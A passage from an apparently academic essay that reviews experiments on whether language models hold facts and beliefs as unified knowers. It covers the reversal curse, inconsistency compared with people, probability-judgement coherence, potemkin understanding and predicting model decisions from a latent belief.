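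Berglund and colleagues suggest that the adjustment stores information about the description in the model's representation of the name. A rational learner might also store the name in its representation of the description, in case someone asks for it later, but next-token training adjusts the model only to improve the current prediction. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified form of the transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all current language models. The relevant weights in the simplified model form a table linking cues to answers. Training on forward facts fills in the links from names to descriptions but leaves those from descriptions to names at zero, so the weights don't favor the right name over any other.

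There is some evidence that the same thing happens in pre-training, which is very different from fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences. Grosse and colleagues (2023), cited by Berglund and colleagues, estimated how much each training example had influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion weights. Examples that presented two items in the same order as the prompt had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. Similarly, when a model translated from English into Mandarin, training texts with the English first influenced it much more than texts with the Mandarin first.

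### Reversing a fact stated in the prompt

The same models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave models each invented fact along with three worked examples, then asked about it in the opposite order. Every size of GPT-3 answered all or nearly all of the questions correctly. That test was easy, because a model could often answer by copying from the sentence just before the question. Lampinen and colleagues made it harder by putting the whole data set in the prompt, so Gemini had to find the right person among many. Gemini still scored close to 100 per cent.

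A model can reverse a fact more easily when the fact is in its prompt than when it is only in its weights. Attention heads can match the description in the question to the same description earlier in the prompt and copy the name beside it. Both parts of the fact come before the question, so their order doesn't matter. To recall a fact from its weights, the model has to rely on whatever links training created.

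Very small models can fail even when the fact is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested GPT-2-type models on sentences about fathers and sons, and reports that they could favour a wrong name when the query reversed the relation. Larger models succeed when the fact is in the prompt, which rules out the explanation that they don't understand what "director of" means or can't recognise that the fact works both ways. They can draw the inference from the prompt but don't do so while learning the fact.

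*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) compares one-way recall in language models with a finding about rats from the early twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry, the rats went straight to the food. They had learned where it was before they had any use for it, which psychologists call latent learning. The paper argues that language models mostly lack this ability when they store facts in their weights, and that animals may owe part of it to episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. In the paper's experiments, a model did much better on reversals when a second system found the relevant training text and put it in the model's context.

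Other facts can sometimes make up for a missing reverse link. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about a network of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real names. The model did better than chance at reversing these facts. If it had learned the equivalent of "birds include eagles", it might work out what eagles are from another training sentence, such as "eagles have wings". The right answer would then show that the model can connect related facts, but not necessarily that it can recall the original sentence in reverse.

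### Names and concepts

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) showed that transformers can learn to reverse facts in their weights. Instead of using names, Wang and Sun represented each person and each relation with a single learnable list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained the models on many facts in both directions, which let the models learn which relations were opposites, and on other facts in one direction only. They then tested the models on the reversed versions of the one-direction facts.

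The researchers scored each answer as one divided by the rank the model gave the right person, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. When Wang and Sun then gave each person an ordinary two-part name, such as a first name and a surname, and trained models on text using these names, accuracy on reversed facts fell to zero.

They propose two reasons, one of which is inconsistency. When a model reads "Mary Stone", its early layers combine the parts of the name into a representation of her. When it is about to produce "Mary Stone", its later layers form a representation of her. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that these two representations are connected, so what the model learns about Mary Stone when it reads her name may not be available when her name is the answer.

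The other reason is entanglement. A model recognises a name by activating a set of internal units, and similar names activate some of the same units. Let the lists α and β record how strongly two names activate each unit, and let *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ be the changes that training calls for in the representations of the two people. In Wang and Sun's simplified analysis, the first person's representation actually changes in proportion to

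(α·α)*g*ₐ + (α·β)*g*ᵦ.

Suppose Tom Smith activates units 1 and 2, and Tom Stone activates units 2 and 3, all with strength 1. If α and β are the activation vectors for Smith and Stone, then α·α is 2 and α·β is 1, so a third of the total weight in the update to Smith's representation comes from what the model is learning about Stone.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the representation of a person instead of the next token of a name. This encourages a model to represent a person the same way whether that person is the cue or the answer, and the models could reverse many facts. They did worse when they had more layers and when more people shared a first name or surname, as the entanglement account predicts. Adding special memory layers that keep names apart improved the results further. Those layers did not help an ordinary next-token model, which suggests that inconsistency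 is the more basic obstacle.

The experiments support the two explanations without proving that they apply to commercial models. Everything in them is artificial, including the names. Wang and Sun also had to specify where in the network its concepts were, and their memory layers assume that each name belongs to exactly one concept, which is not true of real names. Still, the results show that the reversal curse is avoidable in transformers and depends on what they train on and what they have to predict.

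### Teaching the second direction

The most direct remedy is to put the reversed sentences in the training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave a language model the training sentences in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training data. A model fine-tuned on the larger set reversed facts about as well as one that had the original sentences in its prompt.

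Researchers can also change what the model has to predict. In masked training, the model fills in a hidden part of a sentence, so it sometimes has to predict the name from the description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two forms of this. One used models like BERT, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it, and the other used ordinary next-token models trained on a sentence with a gap followed by the complete sentence. The table shows the percentage of reversed questions each kind of model answered correctly when the training data had stated the facts only in the forward direction.

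| Facts | Fill-in-the-blank model | Next-token model with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100 | 99.5 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 |

Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero on all three. So did models trained with either kind of masking when the researchers never hid the item that the reversed question would later ask for. The models that learned the second direction did so because masked training gave them practice in predicting the name from the description, not because they reflected on the first direction.

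Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the models now held each fact as a single item. They compared the internal activity from which a model produced its answer to a forward question with the activity for the reversed question, and found that the two patterns were very different. They also tested whether a simple probe could distinguish a fact paired with its own reverse from the same fact paired with a different one. In the next-token model, the probe could not distinguish the reverse from an unrelated fact. In the fill-in-the-blank model, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

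The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The pretrained models had 340 million and 4 billion weights, small by current standards, and the similarity measurements covered only 20 facts. The probe was linear, so it could detect only simple relationships, and the researchers say that a more complicated link between the two directions might exist. They also measured activity just before the model produced "Daphne Barrington" in one direction and the description in the other, and even a unified knower's internal activity might differ a good deal just before it gave two different answers. The researchers reply that a shared representation should still make the two directions closer to each other than to unrelated facts.

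### Searching for the answer in the forward direction

A model that reasons before answering can sometimes work around this problem. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented celebrities, then rewarded it for reasoning its way to correct answers about some of them and tested it on others. In one successful case, the model had to name a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It went through at least 19 other people, recalling what each was known for and rejecting them one by one, and returned to two it had already ruled out.

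Each step used a forward link, from a name to a description. In effect, the model was doing the search that Bayes' theorem requires, one name at a time. This method works only if the model produces the right name and then checks it accurately, and Gemini did neither reliably. It did better than a model that answered immediately, and better still with several attempts, but still much worse than a model that had the facts in its prompt.

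In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including several that were then at the frontier, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wrote two direct and two reversed questions about each fact. A direct question asks for whichever item comes later in the Wikipedia passage. They compared each model's performance on the two kinds of question, using only the facts it could complete when given the original passage.

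GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of these facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Without reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions. These gaps are far smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments, perhaps because large training sets state many facts in both orders, as Berglund and colleagues anticipated. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025. There appears to be no published reversal test of frontier models released in 2026.

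In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling the answer, but a model could answer these questions correctly after learning only the forward direction. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and offers Oasis as an option, the model can start from "Oasis" and recall the club. Lampinen and colleagues found no such recovery in their fine-tuned model, possibly because they compared the probabilities of four names without listing them in the prompt.

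### Forward and backward recall in people

Berglund and colleagues assume that a person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. The closest experimental evidence comes from studies of word pairs. Participants learn a list of pairs such as *lamp–river*, then see one word from each pair and try to recall the other. Kahana and Caplan (2002) report in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists* that accuracy is almost the same whichever word is the cue.

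Equal accuracy in both directions does not show that people store a pair as a single item, because they might form two links that are equally strong on average but succeed or fail separately. In *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002), the psychologist Michael Kahana argued that we can tell by testing the same pair in both directions and checking whether the results are correlated. Suppose people recall 60 per cent of pairs in each direction. With two unrelated links, they would recall about 36 per cent of the pairs in both directions (0.6 × 0.6). With a single link that always gave the same result both ways, they would recall the full 60 per cent in both. Kahana found that results in opposite directions matched nearly as closely as results from testing the same direction twice, as we would expect from a unified knower with noisy recall.

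Aenugu and Huber caution that averages can make recall look symmetric when it isn't. Someone with a good memory will do well in both directions, and so will anyone tested on an easy pair, even if the two links are separate. The comparison with repeated tests in the same direction helps because it shows how closely two results can match. But researchers still have to separate the strength of a particular link from differences between people and between pairs.

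People, too, sometimes remember things better in one direction than the other. Kahana and Caplan found that when participants learned groups of three words or longer lists, they recalled the next word better than the previous one. Berglund and colleagues mention the alphabet, which people recite more slowly backwards than forwards. To find the letter before Q, many people recite forwards from an earlier letter, much as Gemini went through its list of celebrities. The same may be true of familiar phrases. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"* describes research by Popov and colleagues (2019) suggesting that people have separate forward and backward connections between words that are related in meaning, and can strengthen one more than the other.

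So people and models differ only in degree, but the difference is large. Berglund and colleagues know of no human case in which learning a fact in one direction leaves a person completely unable to recall it in the other. Word pairs are also an imperfect match for their experiment. A participant sees both words at once, expects a test and can rehearse the pair in either order, and in that respect is more like a model with the fact in its context than one that learned it in training.

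### Learning a fact and holding it

Saying that a model knows a fact as a person does could mean that it *learned* the fact as people do, or that it now *holds* the fact as people do. The reversal experiments are more relevant to one of these claims than to the other.

The fine-tuning experiments are strong evidence against the claim about learning. A model trained on dozens of sentences in one order acquires an ability that works only in that order, even though it can reverse the same sentence when it appears in a prompt. A person might forget the sentence, or find one direction harder, but would seldom remember it perfectly in one direction and not at all in the other. Wang and Sun's work on what stops a model from learning the reverse also bears on this claim.

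If a fully trained model's training text often stated a fact in both orders, the model may answer questions in both directions reliably, and its answers alone would not reveal whether it holds the fact as one state or two separate entries. The celebrity test and the results of Calderon and colleagues show that some facts in widely used models are easier to recall in one direction, which fits a fragmented knower. They don't show how a model holds facts it can recall in both directions.

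Changing a fact might show whether a model stores it as one memory or as a separate entry for each direction. A unified knower that learned it was wrong about who composed a piece of music would use the corrected fact whether someone asked about the composer or the piece. Wang and Sun cite a study by Ma and colleagues (2024) in which researchers edited a fact in a model's weights in one direction and the model did not update it in the other. This result supports the idea of separate entries, as does Coda-Forno and colleagues' study of masked training. But editing interferes directly with the weights, and a method designed to alter one association may miss another part of the same memory.

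Kahana's test would avoid that problem, and the figures from Calderon and colleagues allow a rough first attempt. If GPT-5's success in one direction were independent of its success in the other, it would recall about 61 per cent of the facts in both (0.829 × 0.74). It answered all four versions of the question correctly for at least 66 per cent. Success in one direction therefore tends to accompany success in the other, but Aenugu and Huber's warning still applies, because facts that appear often in the training text will be easier to recall from either side. A proper test would compare how closely results match across directions with how closely they match across two wordings in the same direction. Calderon and colleagues' data could support this comparison, since their questions include two wordings in each direction. If the match were just as close across directions, that would be evidence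 that the model holds the fact as a single item, even if it learned the fact very differently from how a person would.

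## Whether models are inconsistent in the ways people are

People contradict themselves too. A defender of human-analogy explanations can argue that if a person can know a fact and still contradict herself about it, a model's contradictions can't show that it doesn't know the fact.

This reply answers critics who treat every contradiction as a refutation, but not those who say that models contradict themselves in ways that people who know a fact do not. A colleague who can't recall your name at a party may still know it, but if he could recall it only when the question contained no spelling mistakes, you would look for another explanation. A fair comparison therefore requires knowing which changes to a question cause contradictions, how often they do so, and whether the speaker corrects the answers when shown them side by side.

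Human results are also a better baseline than an assumed slip rate. If well-informed people contradicted themselves on 20 per cent of reworded questions, a rate of 23 per cent in a model would be almost no reason to think it was unlike them.

### Contradictory beliefs in people

Psychologists had little direct evidence that people hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. People give different answers when asked twice what share of the world's airports is in the United States, but these answers may be guesses. *Do Whales Have Hair?* (Sommer and Lombrozo, 2025) reports two experiments designed to provide better evidence, with predictions registered in advance.

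In the first, 500 American adults each answered three related questions, such as "Do whales have hair?", "Are whales mammals?" and "Do all mammals have hair?" They could choose "I don't know", which reduced guessing. When the questions came in this order, 20.5 per cent of participants gave answers that could not all be true, such as no, yes and yes. In the reverse order, which brought the relevant facts to mind first, only 8 per cent did. Participants then saw their three answers together and could change them. About 70 per cent of those who made a change changed an answer that was causing a contradiction.

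Some participants might simply have reinterpreted a question after reading the next one. The second experiment, with 274 people, tested this by adding questions designed to cause such misunderstandings. Someone can reasonably say that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks are ducks and that male ducks don't lay eggs, because "all ducks" first suggests all species of duck. Only 8 per cent of the people who contradicted themselves about such questions blamed their own answers, compared with 42 per cent for questions like the one about whales. As a cautious estimate, Sommer and Lombrozo count only participants who contradicted themselves, wanted to change an answer and accepted that it had been wrong. These participants made up 8 per cent of the sample.

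These contradictions differ from most that researchers find in models. The whale questions concern three separate facts, so a unified knower could have one settled state about each and still contradict itself. The experiments show that people fail to draw conclusions, but not that they change their answer when someone rewords a single question. They therefore give little reason to think that people share the inconsistency of BERT-large, which gave Adriaan Pauw a different birthplace when "was born in" became "is native to".

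Sommer and Lombrozo think that people check their beliefs for consistency only when those beliefs come to mind together. Checking every combination would be impossible, since someone with 10,000 beliefs would have about 167 billion groups of three to examine.

Models seem to show a similar effect. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for the probabilities of related future events, either in separate chats or together in one. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95 per cent on the review site Rotten Tomatoes than at least 90. Probabilities from separate chats often broke rules like this, while the stronger models were mostly coherent within a single chat. But a model that can see its previous answer can adjust the next one to fit, so coherence within a chat doesn't show that one state produced both answers. Separate chats are also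 a harder test than the whale questions, because a model in a new chat can't see its earlier answers, whereas people remember what they said a minute ago.

### Survey wording and spelling mistakes

Small changes to a survey question can shift people's answers. People are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden, although the two amount to the same thing. In written surveys, they also tend to favour options near the top of a list.

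In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 families for five such effects. They took opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, made 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions, and collected 50 answers to each question from every model. The table shows how many models shifted in the same direction as people, shifted in the opposite direction, or showed no significant shift.

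| Change to the question | Expected shift in people | Same direction | Opposite direction | No significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wording ("Wouldn't you agree…") | More agreement | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | Less support for a ban | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Options in reverse order | Towards options listed first | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| "Don't know" added | Away from the middle option | 5 | 1 | 3 |
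| Middle option removed | Towards mild views on either side | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The models matched people in 21 of the 45 cases, and no model matched them on all five effects. Some of the clearest differences came from the three original Llama 2 models, without chat training, which moved 42 to 60 percentage points in the opposite direction from people on the "forbid" questions. "Yes" was the first option in both versions, so a model that always picked the first option would oppose every ban in one version and support every ban in the other. A preference for the first option could therefore explain much of this result without any reaction to the word "forbid".

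Spelling mistakes also changed the models' answers, although earlier research suggests they should not change people's. The researchers replaced letters, swapped them or scrambled the middles of words, and all nine models' answers shifted significantly in at least some of these tests. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, leading wording increased agreement by 5.5 points, but scrambling the letters of the original questions made it choose the first answer 28.7 points less often. The model may have had trouble processing the questions, because a misspelt word may reach it as a string of unfamiliar tokens. Even so, someone who predicted its answers by imagining a human respondent would expect the leading wording to matter more than the spelling.

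Chat training made this mismatch worse. The chat versions of Llama 2 were generally less sensitive than the original models to changes that affect people's answers, and more sensitive to spelling mistakes.

People who are sure of their opinions are less affected by wording. If models were like people in this respect, the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the shift would always be positive, but it ranged from −0.85 to 0.59, depending on the model and the type of change. A noisy unified knower with a fixed response bias should also be easier to sway when it is unsure, so the negative correlations are hard to reconcile with either such a knower or the human pattern.

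Tjuatja and colleagues put opinion questions to models from 2023, so their results give only indirect evidence about how today's models handle facts. They also did not give their altered questions to people. They relied on earlier studies for the direction of each human effect and did not compare its size in people and models.

Assumptions about people can be wrong. Tjuatja and colleagues give the example of Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick, who found that models did unexpectedly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions and assumed that people would not. When they later tested people, they found that this assumption was false. Giving both groups identical material is safer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) did this, comparing 840 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o with those of 294 people who had judged the same scenarios.

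### Probability judgements

People's probability estimates break the rules of probability in a regular way. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2.

The simplest rule is P(A) + P(not A) = 1. According to support theory, a psychological account of probability judgements summarised in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), people's estimates for a claim and its denial usually add up to about one. But when people judge three or more possibilities that cover every case, the total tends to exceed one.

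An account called the Bayesian Sampler can explain both results. It assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability for each event, θ, but cannot read it off directly. Instead, she brings *N* cases to mind, counts how many include the event and moves her estimate towards one half to allow for the small sample. Her average estimate is

(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β),

where β controls how strongly she moves towards one half. If *N* is 8 and β is 1, this becomes 0.8θ + 0.1.

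Suppose her underlying probability of rain is 0.3. Her average estimates are 0.34 for rain and 0.66 for no rain, which add up to one because the two adjustments cancel out. If she instead considers three possibilities, rain (0.3), dry and cold (0.2), and dry and warm (0.5), her average estimates are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. These add up to 1.10, which breaks the rules of probability even though her underlying probabilities are coherent.

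Zhu and Griffiths did not ask for the probability of "not A" by itself. They used eight more complicated formulas that should each equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

If A is rain and B is cold, the same person's estimates give 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. For people's estimates, formulas with equal numbers of plus and minus terms average close to zero. Formulas with one extra plus term average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as high. All four models showed this pattern for 24 pairs of events about English weather and political or social developments. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the models' estimates varied most near 0.5, as people's do.

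This result favours the human analogy, because the Bayesian Sampler describes a kind of noisy unified knower. Each event has one underlying probability, and the incoherence comes from how the person turns it into an estimate. But other processes could produce the same pattern. A system that answered 0.5 to every question would get 0, 0.5 and 1 on the three kinds of formula without knowing anything about the weather. The models did not do this, but anything that pushed their answers towards the middle would have a similar effect. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that next-token training leads models to perform something like Bayesian inference.

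People tend to judge a claim and its denial consistently, so such pairs are a sharper test of whether models are inconsistent in the ways people are. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracted probabilities for events and their opposites from models' internal activity, and found them more coherent than the probabilities the models reported. However, the extraction method imposed the rules of probability, so some of this coherence came from the method itself.

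Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also used models' own estimates to measure how far they depart from Bayes' theorem when they change their probabilities in response to evidence. Suppose a model gives each of two diagnoses a probability of 0.5 and estimates that a positive test result has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. After a positive result, the first diagnosis should have a probability of 0.8. If the model gives 0.65 when asked directly, its answers do not come from one coherent set of probabilities.

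Some ways of asking a model to take account of evidence produced nearly Bayesian results. With others, the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities described the world poorly, so calculating correctly from them did not help. For the question of whether a model is a unified knower, the more important result is that its apparent degree of belief depended on the method used to obtain it. These results don't show whether the same is true of people.

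The most recent models may be too coherent to resemble people closely. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. Under this law, for example, the chance of a late train must equal the average of its chances with and without snow, weighted by how likely snow is. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about 2 and 3 percentage points for an event with even odds. The models had to infer the probabilities from records in the prompt, so the test measures reasoning in context, not facts in the weights. If a model differs from people by making fewer errors, that difference is not evidence against a single, unified knower.

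### Tests designed for people

If a student correctly defines a haiku, her teacher will expect her to recognise one and probably to write one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this expectation is reasonable for people but not for models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. There are countless possible ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way.
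2. A good exam includes a set of questions that nobody with one of these human misunderstandings could answer entirely correctly. The researchers call this set a keystone.
3. A person who answers every keystone question correctly therefore understands the concept.
4. A model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and so pass the exam without understanding it.

They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name. Formally, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. They prove that a human keystone also works for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations.

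The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that such exams are valid *only if* models misunderstand concepts as people do. The proof doesn't show this. A model that misunderstood a haiku as having forty lines would be making a mistake no person makes, but the exam would catch it because the model would define a haiku incorrectly. An exam is valid for models as long as no model that misunderstands the concept could answer every question correctly. The weaker conclusion is still important, because an exam designed around human mistakes isn't guaranteed to meet this condition.

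Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology to find out whether models can pass tests without understanding the concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified about 28 per cent of examples and failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that involved writing or editing one. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

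These rates are too high to be occasional slips, but the study had no human control group. The researchers say only that people who understood the concept would not make some of these mistakes. That may be true of the rhyme, but it is less obvious for the psychology questions, in which models had to match experts' judgements about posts from an online forum. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with an expert about whether a particular post shows it. The whale experiment shows that people can accept a general rule and not apply it to a familiar case.

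Mancoridis and colleagues accept that defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding it. In a further analysis, they also required the models to classify several examples correctly, and found that this made later success only modestly more likely. This strengthens their case, although their standard for later success was demanding, with ten further questions. If a model had to get all ten right to pass, one with a 90 per cent chance on each would pass only about 35 per cent of the time.

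The formal argument also assumes that a model has one interpretation of each concept, which is close to assuming that it is a unified knower. The researchers tested this by having models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then asking them, in a separate query, whether it was an example. OpenAI's GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and its reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o may therefore have had no stable interpretation of some concepts, rather than a stable one that differs from people's.

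The o3-mini result did not carry over to a second test, in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them correctly or deliberately wrongly, and then graded the answers. About a third of the time, o3-mini's grades differed from the intended ones. The researchers treat every difference as a misunderstanding of the concept, but some may come from mistakes in writing the question or working out its answer.

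Mancoridis and colleagues limit their argument to concepts, but it also applies to facts. When a person correctly names the director of a film, we expect her to recognise the director's name and recall the film, so we treat one correct answer as evidence that she knows the whole fact. This expectation was almost always wrong for the GPT-3 models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned. It is much more reliable for GPT-5, which did only somewhat worse on Calderon and colleagues' reversed questions.

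## Predicting many answers from one estimated belief

If you know that a doctor thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, you can predict that she will order a test, give a high figure when a colleague asks how likely the disease is, and accept a bet on it at even odds. Smolin and Wilder tested whether language models are predictable in the same way. They asked a model many different questions about one case, used some of its answers to estimate a latent belief (a single number for how likely the model considers a claim to be), and predicted its other answers from that number. The predictions were accurate for the most capable models. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can have something like one belief about each case. However, the experiment tested how models judge evidence in the prompt, not how they recall facts from their weights.

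### Sixteen questions about each case

The researchers used three tasks. In one, the model reads details about a patient from a US health survey, such as age, weight and diabetes, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads what two groups of participants saw in a social-science survey experiment and predicts which group gave the higher average response.

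Nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3-4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases per task. Three prompts asked how likely the claim was, as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard up to the model. The remaining 12 came in groups of three that posed the same choice in different terms, for example:

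- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3 per cent.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.
- Decide whether to screen the patient, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person.

Let *p* be the probability of disease. The bet wins 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above one third. The average loss is 1 − *p* with screening and 2*p* without it, so screening is better when *p* is above one third. A model that estimates the risk at 40 per cent should therefore answer yes to all three questions, and one that estimates it at 20 per cent should answer no to all three. The other groups used bets at 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which correspond to thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

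### From a belief to a decision

Smolin and Wilder link the latent belief to each decision with this formula:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*)

Here *z* is the latent belief, a number between 0 and 1. The decision *a* equals 1 if the model takes the action that would be appropriate if the claim were true, such as screening the patient, and Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) is the probability that it does so given its belief. The logit of a probability *p* is its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 50 per cent. β, which must be positive, measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and α measures how inclined the model is to take the action when *z* is 50 per cent.

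Suppose α is 1.39 and β is 2 for one of the screening prompts. If *z* is 0.5 for a patient, its logit is zero, so the log-odds of screening are 1.39 and the probability is 80 per cent. If *z* is 0.2, its logit is −1.39, and the probability falls to 20 per cent. The model is equally likely to screen or not when *z* is one third, so it follows the 33.3 per cent threshold, but loosely. If β were 6 and α were 4.16, the threshold would be the same, but the two probabilities would be about 98 and 2 per cent.

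Each patient has one *z* for all decision prompts, while α and β depend only on the prompt. The formula has the same structure as the margin model of option order, with β logit(*z*) as the content lead and α as the fixed bonus, so it describes a noisy unified knower. Because the action was always option A, α also includes any preference for the first option.

These restrictions matter because a single number could otherwise fit almost any behaviour. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that we can make sense of anything a system does by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences to it. The formula requires that a stronger belief make the matching action more likely.

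### How well one number predicts

The researchers fitted α and β on some of the cases and tested the predictions on about 100 others in each task. They estimated *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured accuracy mainly by concordance. For a screening prompt, they took pairs of patients where the model had screened only one, and counted how often the prediction was higher for that patient. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

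For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Because each answer was a single random draw at temperature 1, even exact knowledge of a model's belief would not have been enough to predict every answer.

In a harder test, the researchers used the same α and β for all the prompts, and the only information about each prompt they put into the formula was the threshold it implied. They fitted the formula to two of the three ways of posing the decision, or to two of the three tasks, and predicted the third. For the best models, it still accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. An observer could therefore predict how such a model would bet on a game of Werewolf without having seen it bet or play. For an interpretationist, such predictions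 are direct evidence of belief.

GPT-5.6 Terra also came close to using the threshold it was given, regardless of how the prompt posed the decision. Weaker models changed their threshold with the wording, and often required a higher probability than the given threshold before accepting a bet. Such a model might put a patient's risk at 50 per cent and still refuse a bet at 2 to 1. Concordance does not penalise this, as long as the model is more willing to bet on patients it considers more likely to be ill. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models can also have degrees of belief, but don't reliably translate them into probabilities and decisions.

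Other framing effects can still be large. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a system called Jev on a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one with the same average value. Describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability it gave to the risky option by about 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the scenario, the same change lowered that probability by about 11 points. A fixed bias towards risk when facing losses can't explain both results. But this test concerned preferences, and a system can change its preference between two equally good options without changing its beliefs.

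Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two latent numbers instead of one, but this did not noticeably improve the predictions. If the models had used one belief when reporting probabilities and another when betting, the second number should have helped. However, this test could detect separate beliefs only if the models drew on them differently across the 16 prompts, and none of the prompts negated or reversed a question.

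### Do decisions reveal more than reports?

A model's answer to the one prompt that asked for a numerical probability was nearly as useful for prediction as its answers to all the other prompts together. For the best models, it provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power, measured by how far concordance rose above chance.

Even so, a reported probability can leave out information that affects the model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe two conditions that a report must meet if it expresses the belief behind a decision. The decisions should shift in only one direction as the reported probability rises, and once we know the report, knowing the decision should not help us predict the truth any better. Suppose a model reports the same 30 per cent risk for many patients but diagnoses only some of them. If the patients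 it diagnoses are ill more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that its reports left out.

The researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for probabilities and decisions about the same patients in separate chats. They used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, which gave 16 combinations of model and medical task. In all 16, the decisions contained information that the reported probabilities did not, though often not much. Taking the decisions into account reduced the squared error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions usually shifted in the right direction as the reported probability rose, with one clear exception.

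A noisy unified knower could also produce this extra information. If the reported number is a rounded or otherwise imperfect reading of a belief, the decision gives a second reading of the same belief. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reduces this problem by asking for the probability five times and averaging the answers. Yamin and colleagues say that when a model passes, the result is closer to failing to disprove its report than to proving that it holds the belief, since a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

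### Stated reasons for a choice

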